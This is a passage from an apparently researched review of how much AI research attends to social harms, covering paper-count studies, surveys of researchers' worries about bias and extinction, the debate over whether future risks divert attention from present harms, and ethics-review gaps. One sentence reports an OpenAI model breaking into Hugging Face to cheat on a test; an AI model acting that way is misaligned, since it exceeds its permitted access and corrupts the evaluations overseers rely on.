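Six people cannot read every AI paper, so Birhane and colleagues used their own annotations to train programs to identify the values in papers, with poor results. In a test on 300 sentences, the programs scored around 0.5 or lower for most values, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms. They did well at spotting appeals to accuracy, since authors who care about accuracy tend to use the word. They could not learn to spot a value like justice because the annotations contained no examples of it.

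Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used their program for an easier task, classifying each sentence by one broad criterion, whether it expresses an ethical value or a social concern. They call the degree to which a paper expresses such values or concerns its societal orientation.

The study covered 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, a public website where researchers share their work, often before peer review. The papers came from the site's categories for artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society. Two assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by hand, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The program learned from these labels, then went through the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the whole collection. It was right on 94% of the sentences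 held back for testing.

A paper can mention society in passing, so Markus and colleagues also measured whether its main research question was societal. They used a language model to identify each paper's question from its title and abstract, then ran the question through the same program. About 12% of papers had a societal research question. Societal orientation showed no clear trend over the eleven years.

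### What counted as a social concern

The 12% covers far more than the study of AI's harms. The assistants were told that even a brief mention was enough, such as using political tweets as data, and were given "This tool could support mental health monitoring" as an example of a societal sentence. Medical imaging was among the most common topics in the results. A program that finds tumours may do a lot of good, but a paper can describe how to build one without discussing whom it might misdiagnose. The paper acknowledges that its measure does not distinguish between kinds of concern, or between papers that promote a use of AI and papers that criticise it.

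The program's errors could also inflate the totals, because when few sentences are societal, even a low error rate on the others produces many false flags. Social concerns were much more common in the test than in ordinary papers, since about half of the labelled sentences were chosen because they contained words like "fairness" or "misinformation". Suppose the program labels 94% of societal sentences correctly and 94% of the others. In a set of papers where 2% of sentences are societal, it would flag 1.9% of all sentences correctly and another 5.9% by mistake, or 7.8% in total. Its real error rate on ordinary text may be lower, but errors of this size would matter, because the average that Markus and colleagues report for teams made up only of computer scientists is also 7.8%.

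Counting only sentences that the program classified with at least 80% confidence lowered the average for computer scientists from 7.7% to 4.3%, and the average for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars from 20.4% to 13.3%. The second group's average was higher with or without this threshold, so the gap between the groups is more trustworthy than either average.

### A total that does not add up

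Markus and colleagues also state that 26% of all sentences were societal, which seems inconsistent with the averages they report for the different kinds of team.

| Team | Average share of societal sentences | Papers with a societal research question |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 7.8% | 8% |
| With natural scientists or doctors | 13.2% | not stated |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars | 20.9% | 35% |
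| With both | 12.5% | not stated |

An overall average cannot be higher than the highest group average. Teams made up only of computer scientists apparently wrote about three-quarters of the papers. One sentence gives 75% as the share written by *interdisciplinary* teams, but the paper also says that computer-science teams wrote most of the papers every year, so the labels must have been switched. Even if all the other teams had averaged 20.9%, the overall average would be only about 11%.

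The 26% is probably a mistake, or the result of a different calculation that the preprint does not explain. Counting all sentences together gives long papers more weight, which could raise the total if long papers were much more concerned with society, but the team's statistical model found that they were slightly less so. The 12% for research questions fits the team figures well.

The software that extracted sections from the files found no abstract in 86% of papers, no introduction in 18% and no conclusion in 35%. Only 35 papers lacked all three, so nearly every paper had some text to analyze. But comparing one paper's introduction with another's conclusion adds noise, because authors often discuss society in only one of those sections.

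### Computer scientists on their own

Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49.0% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024.

This does not mean that 71.2% of what computer scientists wrote was about society. It is their share of a total that showed no clear growth relative to the size of the literature. Still, the change is real on these figures. With about three-quarters of the papers and 49% of the societal sentences, computer scientists in 2014 were writing about two-thirds as much on society per paper as the field as a whole. By 2024 they had nearly caught up with the average. (This assumes that papers from different kinds of team are about equally long.)

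Meanwhile, the contribution of teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, partly because these teams wrote a shrinking share of the papers. Crawford and Calo had asked for more attention to society and for more disciplines to be involved. On this evidence, computer scientists gave society more attention but increasingly worked by themselves. However, many social scientists who study AI publish in their own fields' journals, which the collection leaves out, so their work may have grown without showing up here. Authors' field labels also came from their earlier publications, so a computer scientist who had spent years working on bias could still count as a pure computer scientist.

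### Why the results are so far apart

| Study | Papers | Text examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prates and colleagues | Four flagship conferences, 2016 | Title | Any of 28 words | 0.8% |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 highly cited papers | Four main sections | Any mention of a societal need | 32% |
| Birhane and colleagues | The same 100 papers | Four main sections | Any mention of possible harm | 2% |
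| Markus and colleagues | 101,919 papers on arXiv | Research question | An ethical value or social issue | 12% |

An imaginary paper called "Deep Networks for Reading Chest Scans" opens by noting that many hospitals have too few radiologists, but it does not discuss what happens when the program is wrong. The title search would miss it. Birhane and colleagues would record a societal need and no mention of harm. Markus and colleagues would probably classify its research question as societal, since public health is on their list of issues. Each result would be correct under that study's rules.

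The real paper about the asthma patients also has no ethics word in its title, so it would score the same as the imaginary one in the title search. Only a reader looking for harms would see the difference. The 2% is therefore the most relevant of these figures to Crawford and Calo's complaint, even though it comes from the smallest and least typical sample.

The studies also drew on different collections of papers. Markus and colleagues included arXiv's category for computers and society, which raises the measured level of attention to ethics and social impact, and left out its category for machine learning, where much of the general research on methods appears. Prates and colleagues counted only papers that had passed peer review at conferences whose instructions to reviewers did not mention ethics, at least in 2014.

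Comparing 0.8% for 2016 with 12% for 2014 to 2024 therefore can't show that attention grew, which would require applying a single method over several years.

### More papers, but how much more of the field?

The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, has such a series. The latest edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). For its chapter on responsible AI, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* searched for keywords in papers from six conferences: AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and two that specialise in ethics, AIES and FAccT. In that chapter, responsible AI covers fairness, privacy, transparency, and safety and security.

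The number of papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Safety and security was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency with 405, and privacy with 248. Some papers belong to more than one topic.

At each of the four general conferences, however, papers about responsible AI made up close to 8% of the total in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019. If a conference grows from 1,000 papers to 4,600 and 8% are about responsible AI at both sizes, the number of those papers rises from 80 to 368, but the other 92% are still about other topics.

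The growth in the number of papers is a good answer to the claim that the research does not exist. A hospital that wants to test a diagnostic program benefits from every useful paper, whatever else the conference published. The flat share is better evidence about priorities, and it suggests that the community gives the subject about the same priority as before. No study establishes what the right share would be, and Crawford and Calo did not name one. A share of 8% could be plenty if the work is good and the people who build products use it.

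The number of cases in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm from AI, rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That is a 55% increase, compared with 19% for the papers. The database depends heavily on English-language news, so some of its growth may come from more reporting.

Keyword searches are still imprecise in 2026. Stanford HAI's search counted only 67% of papers as responsible AI at FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency, and only 55% at AIES. If the search misses a similar proportion elsewhere, the true share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences is above 8%, perhaps 12% or more.

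The series also contains some abrupt changes. AAAI's share fell from about 13% to 8% in one year. The number of papers from the United States dropped from 788 to 394, exactly half, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Researchers rarely change topics that quickly, and a change in how papers were counted seems at least as likely an explanation.

The November 2026 study *Whose Safety?* differs from the AI Index on the overall share. It counts papers on AI safety and AI ethics separately at ten conferences, some of them on language processing and three on ethics.

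| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety, share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics, share of all accepted papers | about 5% | about 6% |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while their share stayed between 5% and 7%, which matches the AI Index pattern. The share of safety papers, however, grew roughly thirteenfold, and by 2025 they slightly outnumbered ethics papers. Together, the two subjects grew from about 5% of accepted papers to as much as 12%. The results may differ from the AI Index partly because the two counts cover different conferences, and possibly also because safety researchers have adopted new terms that an older keyword list would miss.

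*Whose Safety?* also looks at racial harm, the issue in the COMPAS dispute and in Sweeney's study. Papers focusing on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but they never made up more than 7% of ethics research. The 69 papers were about one in 290 of those the ten conferences accepted that year.

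## What researchers say worries them, and whether future risks crowd out present harms

Only a small share of the papers at flagship conferences deal with ethics or safety, but researchers who work on other topics, such as image compression, may still care about both. Large surveys of researchers since 2019 suggest that few are indifferent. The surveys give very different impressions of how many researchers fear human extinction, mostly because their questions about it differ.

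### One worry each

The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI papers posted on arXiv since 2020. The team analysed 4,260 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and four out of five were men.

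Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table shows a selection of the categories.

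| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk, but that number depends on how they defined the categories. Adding the closely related worries of alignment and control, superintelligent AI and loss of human agency brings the total to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Worries about present harms are also split across many categories, including bias, privacy and inequality. However the categories are grouped, most researchers named a more ordinary worry than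 AI taking over.

Asking people to name one worry shows what they put first, but very little about how much else concerns them. The 95% who did not name bias may still care about it, and a large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others. The makeup of the field also affects the ranking, since 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men.

Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. A researcher with this worry cares about society but may blame users and see no reason to change their own research. Yet two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, so most seem to reject the idea that only those who deploy a system are responsible.

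The response rate is a serious weakness. The paper reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 4% of the people invited gave usable replies. The survey offered no payment, and researchers with no interest in AI's social effects probably ignored the email more often than others. Besides the 1.4% who wrote that nothing worried them, 542 people left the box empty. Counting all of those as unworried would bring the total to about 14% of the sample. Unworried researchers would then be a majority of the field only if they were at most one-sixth as likely as their colleagues to take part, which is possible but seems unlikely.

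Researchers also gave these answers two years before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and they might well rank their worries differently now.

### Concern before and since ChatGPT

Researchers were already expressing concern in 2019. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 17% of those they contacted, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each respondent saw five issues from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage them over the next ten years. Nearly every issue averaged around 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The top five were privacy, mass surveillance, the safety of driverless cars, failures of critical AI systems and bias in criminal justice, which ProPublica had examined three years earlier in its investigation of COMPAS.

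Respondents can call an issue important without acting on it, particularly when the question is about what companies and governments should do. Some of their other answers are closer to describing their own behavior. Of those surveyed, 59% supported reviewing research before publication if it had some chance of doing harm, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The answers about resigning are still predictions about a situation that most respondents had never faced.

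The AAAI survey is weaker evidence. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students, for a report on the future of AI research. Participants chose which topics to answer questions about, and judging by the percentages, about 160 answered those on ethics and safety. These people probably care about ethics more than their colleagues do, so their answers may not hold for the rest of the field. Of this group, 75% considered misinformation one of the most pressing ethical challenges, 59% said the same of privacy, and 58% were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. One complained that their students "graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

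A 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence against indifference. It sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. Only 0.2% were indifferent, while 41% expected both high risks and high benefits.

Concerned researchers don't necessarily study social effects or even read about them. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation on the London survey, found that respondents hoped AI would have human values built in but paid no attention to the work of social scientists. This fits the methodological part of Crawford and Calo's complaint. A researcher may dislike biased risk scores without knowing how a court uses them.

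### Asking about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at the five flagship conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. The 2,778 people who replied were 15% of those contacted.

About half of the respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Bias that deepens injustice, for example in hiring, ranked just above a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals.

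False information worried 86% of researchers in this earlier survey and 8.8% in the London one. The difference could come from the question format rather than a change in opinion, since respondents to the earlier survey could say they were very concerned about all 11 developments, while the London team asked for one worry. Questions about extinction produce a similar spread of results.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
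|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | If machines come to outdo people at every task, how likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction? | 38% gave at least a 10% chance |
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 47% gave at least 10% |
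| Grace and colleagues | How likely is this to happen because people cannot control AI? | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is it within 100 years? | 41% gave at least 10% |

A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction in the distant future and still worry most about fake videos at the next election. But 10% is a very high chance that everybody dies, and if so many researchers meant it literally, more than 3% would probably name it first. Perhaps they think the danger is far off or that they can do nothing about it, or they may have picked a number without much thought.

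Tom Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had co-written the January 2015 open letter, suspected the latter. He declined an invitation to the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

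The assumption does matter. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of disaster at 5%, but a headline that leaves out the "if" would report 10%. However, the last three questions in the table do not contain the assumption, and their medians were still 5% or 10%, so Dietterich's objection to the wording cannot explain the whole result.

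He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the answers lend this some support. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet slightly more people gave the narrower risk at least a 10% chance. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance, but careful estimates should have been lower for loss of control. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the danger varied by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

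Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at AI Impacts, replied to Dietterich that it was worth finding out whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers other critics. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily choose to take part based on their views on extinction. Respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people.

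This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried activists produced the result, but not to Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis. If people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everybody else, that number may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts also admits that it is unclear which disasters people had in mind, since the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

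Asking experts about each risk separately produces even more alarming figures. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85% or more. The risks certainly overlap, but the calculation shows how quickly separate estimates add up when experts don't have to make them consistent with each other.

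Neither of the two big surveys came from a neutral party. AI Impacts has had funding from organisations worried about existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to that worry. Each team also has fair complaints about the other's methods. AI Impacts points out that the O'Donovan survey had a much lower response rate and left out about a fifth of the completed responses. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and keeps them from describing the risk in their own way.

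Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. The survey therefore probably understates concern about present harms in the wider research community, though it may still reflect the views of researchers at the flagship conferences well.

### What diversion would require

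Most researchers in these surveys worry about present harms, and many also think a disaster is possible. The diversion claim is that worrying about a disaster reduces concern about present harms, or at least reduces work on them. Crawford and Calo's summary line referred to fears "distracting researchers", and the complaint became more prominent after ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told *Scientific American* that vague talk of extinction was being used as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

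Concern about future risks diverts resources from present harms only if it draws on something limited that would otherwise have gone to them, such as front-page space, a foundation's budget or people trained in machine learning. Suppose a donor gives $5 million for research on controlling advanced AI. The gift diverts money from present harms if the donor cancels a grant for studying risk scores to pay for it, but not if the money would otherwise have gone to preventing nuclear war.

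The second case is quite plausible. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, writes that people who take a very long view compare advanced AI with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly consider near-term AI as an alternative.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, argues that concern about one kind of harm might even increase concern about the other. Someone who reads about a machine escaping human control may also wonder who is checking the software at the local hospital.

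### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the diversion claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had adapted from real ones to give them the same style. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

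Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who saw the headlines about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
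|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's ability to cause them (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Seriousness (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Seriousness (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised the p-values because they tested many hypotheses, and the more differences one tests for, the more will appear by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear change in the table is an increase.

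The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points in experiment 1 and 0.25 in experiment 3 on the five-point scale. So people noticed what they were reading, but it did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms.

The fall of 0.42 in experiment 2 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Experiment 3 did not reproduce it. Based on the figures in the table and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect on seriousness in experiment 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.2 on a ten-point scale would hardly matter. But all the participants in experiment 3 were American, while half of those in experiment 2 were British, so these results cannot rule out a larger effect in Britain.

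*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which overstates the finding. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The main difficulty is that ratings don't force people to choose between harms. A participant can give both kinds a 9, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The first two experiments also asked people to rank harms, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. All three experiments also measured the effect of five headlines immediately after people read them, whereas critics worry about years of alarming coverage.

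### Researchers and funders are different

Even a perfect experiment on the public would not settle the original accusation, because Crawford and Calo's summary line was about researchers. Reading about extinction does not require members of the public to give anything up, but researchers, funders and legislators have limited time and money, so they could care as much about present harms as before and still do less about them. A doctoral student who spends four years on controlling future systems cannot spend those years on biased medical software as well. A foundation has a fixed sum to give away each year, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings.

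Researchers also know the subject far better than the average participant, so five headlines would probably not change their views much. Their priorities are more likely to depend on what their supervisors work on and what they can get funding for.

In the London survey of researchers, 5% of people who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, against 1% of people who did not. They were also more likely to name privacy, by 5% to 2%. If concern about future risks crowded out concern about present harms, they would have been less likely to name privacy. The result may partly reflect the question, which allowed only one answer. Ten per cent of people who did not consider artificial general intelligence inevitable named hype, against 2% of those who did, so fewer of their answers were left for other worries.

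Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 70% said yes, up from 49% in 2016. Half of the respondents saw a description of this research that included bias among its examples, but this made no difference to the answers. If researchers saw work on bias as competing with work on AI's other risks, adding bias to the description might have lowered support.

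*Whose Safety?* provides more direct evidence because it measures the work researchers do, by counting papers at ten conferences. Safety papers caught up with ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, but ethics kept its share of the total, so the growth in safety evidently did not reduce that share. Safety could still have taken people and money that would otherwise have made ethics grow too, and a count of papers would not show this.

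### A different dividing line

Baum thinks another division matters more than the one between the two camps. Some researchers, whom he calls "intellectualists", develop AI for its intellectual interest, while "societalists" develop it for its effects on society. People who worry about biased courts and people who worry about extinction both belong with the societalists, even if they dislike each other's priorities. In his view, they should stop competing and try to persuade the intellectualists.

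Baum made the point by rewriting a passage from Crawford's June 2016 essay. She had called "hand-wringing" about superintelligent machines a distraction from discrimination. In Baum's version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", which means celebrating each advance without asking how it affects people. His list of neglected problems ranges from inequality at work to the possible extinction of humanity.

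The publication figures support his view. If safety and ethics together made up about 12% of the papers in 2025, 88% were about something else. Moving every safety researcher to ethics would only have doubled the share of ethics papers, while persuading one in five of the remaining authors to switch would have nearly quadrupled it. Grace and colleagues' survey is also consistent with his view. In it, 54% of respondents said Russell's argument about badly specified goals pointed to a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. They seem to have treated future risks much as Andrew Ng treated ethics in 2015, as a worthwhile subject for other people to work on.

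Some work also helps both camps. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda on preventing accidents in AI systems, which people on both sides praised. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell likewise call the division an "artificial schism" in their chapter on ethics and safety in the AAAI report. In AAAI's survey, 56% of respondents wanted the two communities to coordinate more, although people strongly opposed to the other camp may not have answered.

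Baum does not resolve the conflict, and he explains why in his own paper. Someone who gives equal weight to every future life may conclude that racial bias in today's courts matters little compared with the survival of humanity. If this person has only one grant to award, it will not go to research on courts. An alliance can increase the total budget, but its members still have to divide it. Baum's distinction between researchers motivated by curiosity and those motivated by concern for society also leaves out people who work on AI mainly because it pays well.

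### Evidence that would decide it

Grant records could show whether funders moved money from present harms to future risks. The records would need to cover each funder's yearly spending on both, starting before 2014. Suppose a foundation starts to fund research on controlling advanced AI, and its spending on fairness research falls from $10 million to $7 million. Over the same years, similar foundations that don't fund work on future risks raise their spending on fairness from $10 million to $12 million. The comparison suggests that fairness research lost $5 million, provided the foundations would otherwise have behaved alike. If the first foundation's spending on fairness had also risen to $12 million, the comparison would show no diversion. Records of rejected applications would also help, because a funder may turn down good proposals on bias without cutting an existing grant.

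For careers, the best test would compare people who narrowly won an AI safety fellowship with people who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in ability and interests. If many of those who missed out went on to study bias or privacy, the fellowships were drawing people away from work on present harms. If they mostly went to technology companies to improve products, the fellowships were drawing on the large group that Baum wants to persuade. Researchers could also repeat the headline experiment with grant reviewers, asking them to divide a fixed budget afterwards instead of rating their concern.

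## Reasons given for the neglect

Most AI researchers worry that AI may harm people, but few of their papers mention it. Critics have blamed gaps in ethics oversight, career incentives, researchers' poor training, a belief that technical work is neutral, company money, and the narrow range of people who become AI researchers. Most of these explanations began as arguments in essays and reports. Two teams have since interviewed researchers about how they handle social harm in their own work and why they don't do more.

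*"That's important, but..."* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all did applied research that could lead to systems for the public. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so as a regular part of a project, and four said they spent no time on it. They mostly responded to problems after they arose. Eighteen recalled a project with unintended effects, and some had responded by changing the project, moving to a new subject or dropping an idea.

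For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023. Two of the 25 researchers had since moved to universities. All of them published papers, so they belonged to the research community, but their work could also end up in a product.

Interviews with 45 people can show how a cause works, but not how common it is. People also tend to blame their circumstances for not doing things they feel they should have done, so a complaint about pressure is weaker evidence than an account of a particular decision.

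### Ethics oversight

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve most research on human subjects before it begins. The government introduced this system after a series of scandals, most notoriously the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. The main regulation, known as the Common Rule, suits a doctor who experiments on patients better than a programmer who works with records. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, argued that much of data science therefore escapes review. (Kate Crawford also co-wrote the *Nature* article.)

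Suppose a researcher downloads ProPublica's file of Broward County defendants and trains a new risk score on it. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, so a company using its own money could generally skip the review. At a university with a federal grant, the project would need review only if it involved human subjects. Under the definition universities have had to follow since January 2019, people count as human subjects if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening in their lives or interacting with them, and they can also count if the investigator uses private information that identifies them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

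The researcher has never met the defendants. The file contains their names, but it is public. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) exempts the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available. Another exemption covers data that the researcher records without identifying anyone, as long as the researcher does not contact people or work out who they are. Much of the data used in machine learning, such as photographs from public websites or hospital records without names, probably qualifies for one of these exemptions.

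Even if a board reviewed the project, it could not object that judges might misuse the score, because under the rule boards "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the research findings. The defendants whom judges would later score are also not subjects of the research.

Police work can fall outside the rule at an earlier step, because collecting and analysing records for a criminal justice agency does not count as research if the law authorises it and its only purpose is criminal justice. University engineers built Chicago's list from arrest records, which looks much like this kind of work, although they did so under an earlier version of the rule.

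Metcalf and Crawford think the rule wrongly assumes that the risk to people depends on how a researcher gets data, not on what the researcher does with it. New York City's taxi commission, for example, released records of 173 million rides in 2013 with the drivers' identities disguised. Others quickly identified the drivers and could work out their incomes. One researcher showed that the stops drivers made at prayer times might reveal which of them were devout Muslims.

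Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study how emotions spread, and a Cornell University researcher helped to analyse the results. Cornell's review board treated the data as already existing, so it did not require further review of his part as research on human subjects. Facebook, as a private company, did not need independent approval for the experiment itself.

Part of Metcalf and Crawford's criticism is out of date. They were writing about the current rule's 2015 draft, which would have excluded most data science outside medicine from review. The final version, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), dropped the new "excluded" category. But it kept the exemption for public data and also dropped a proposed set of standard privacy safeguards.

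The gap could cause neglect because nobody makes researchers stop and think. The interviews suggest it also gives them false reassurance. One of the academics in Do and colleagues' study trusted that the board "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of a project, though others knew it did not. At the companies, all but two of the 25 researchers confused protecting the people in a study with preventing harm to society. One of them, when asked for an example of assessing social impact, described protecting participants' privacy. Some who made this mistake specialised in responsible AI.

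More ethics reviews may not help if they keep their current scope. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), review boards used to be rare in computer science but are becoming more common. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, reports that machine-learning projects are typically reviewed if they involve human subjects or paid annotators, but rarely for their wider effects on society. As more researchers obtain approval, more of them may think they have dealt with ethics, even if no one has reviewed those wider effects.

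Boards can also hinder useful research. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which doctors followed a simple checklist when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives in 18 months, but the team faced penalties for not getting consent from every patient and practitioner. They also cite an older warning that consent rules could block research on racist landlords. Such rules could also block someone from testing a company's software for bias.

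The ban on considering long-range effects applies to every discipline, so it cannot by itself explain why AI researchers would neglect social impact more than other researchers do. The difference may lie in what happens after publication. A new drug has to go through trials before doctors can prescribe it, while a company can put a new machine-learning method into a product within weeks.

### What a career rewards

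Machine-learning researchers often compete on benchmarks, which are public datasets with an agreed task and method of scoring. Suppose the best program recognises 99.5% of 10,000 faces and a new one recognises 99.6%. The new program makes 40 errors instead of 50, which could be enough for a paper. Its score is the same whether the errors are spread evenly or all 40 affect people from one ethnic group. A researcher who spends three months checking whom the errors affect may learn something important, but that work won't improve the program's score.

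Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that this system pushes social questions out of research. They use "dead zone" to mean methods, norms and measures of success that resist scrutiny. They contrast confident claims about facial recognition with the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after the technology misidentified him. Their argument is conceptual. They present no new data, do not connect the arrest to any particular paper, and leave tracing such connections to future work.

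The interviews provide more direct evidence. Several academics told Do and colleagues that thinking about consequences competed with publishing quickly. A professor of human-computer interaction said that AI researchers could start a project and have a paper written within three months. Another professor thought that junior faculty did not have "enough oxygen" to consider these issues.

At the companies, speed and enthusiasm mattered more than publication. One researcher working on a program that swaps faces in images worried about misuse, especially by users under 18. The researcher was new and wanted to prove the research was valuable, so they said nothing to an excited manager. Another team felt uncomfortable releasing a computer vision program that treated gender as binary, but the product manager pressed them to move quickly. In both cases, the researchers had seen the problem, so ignorance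 does not explain the neglect.

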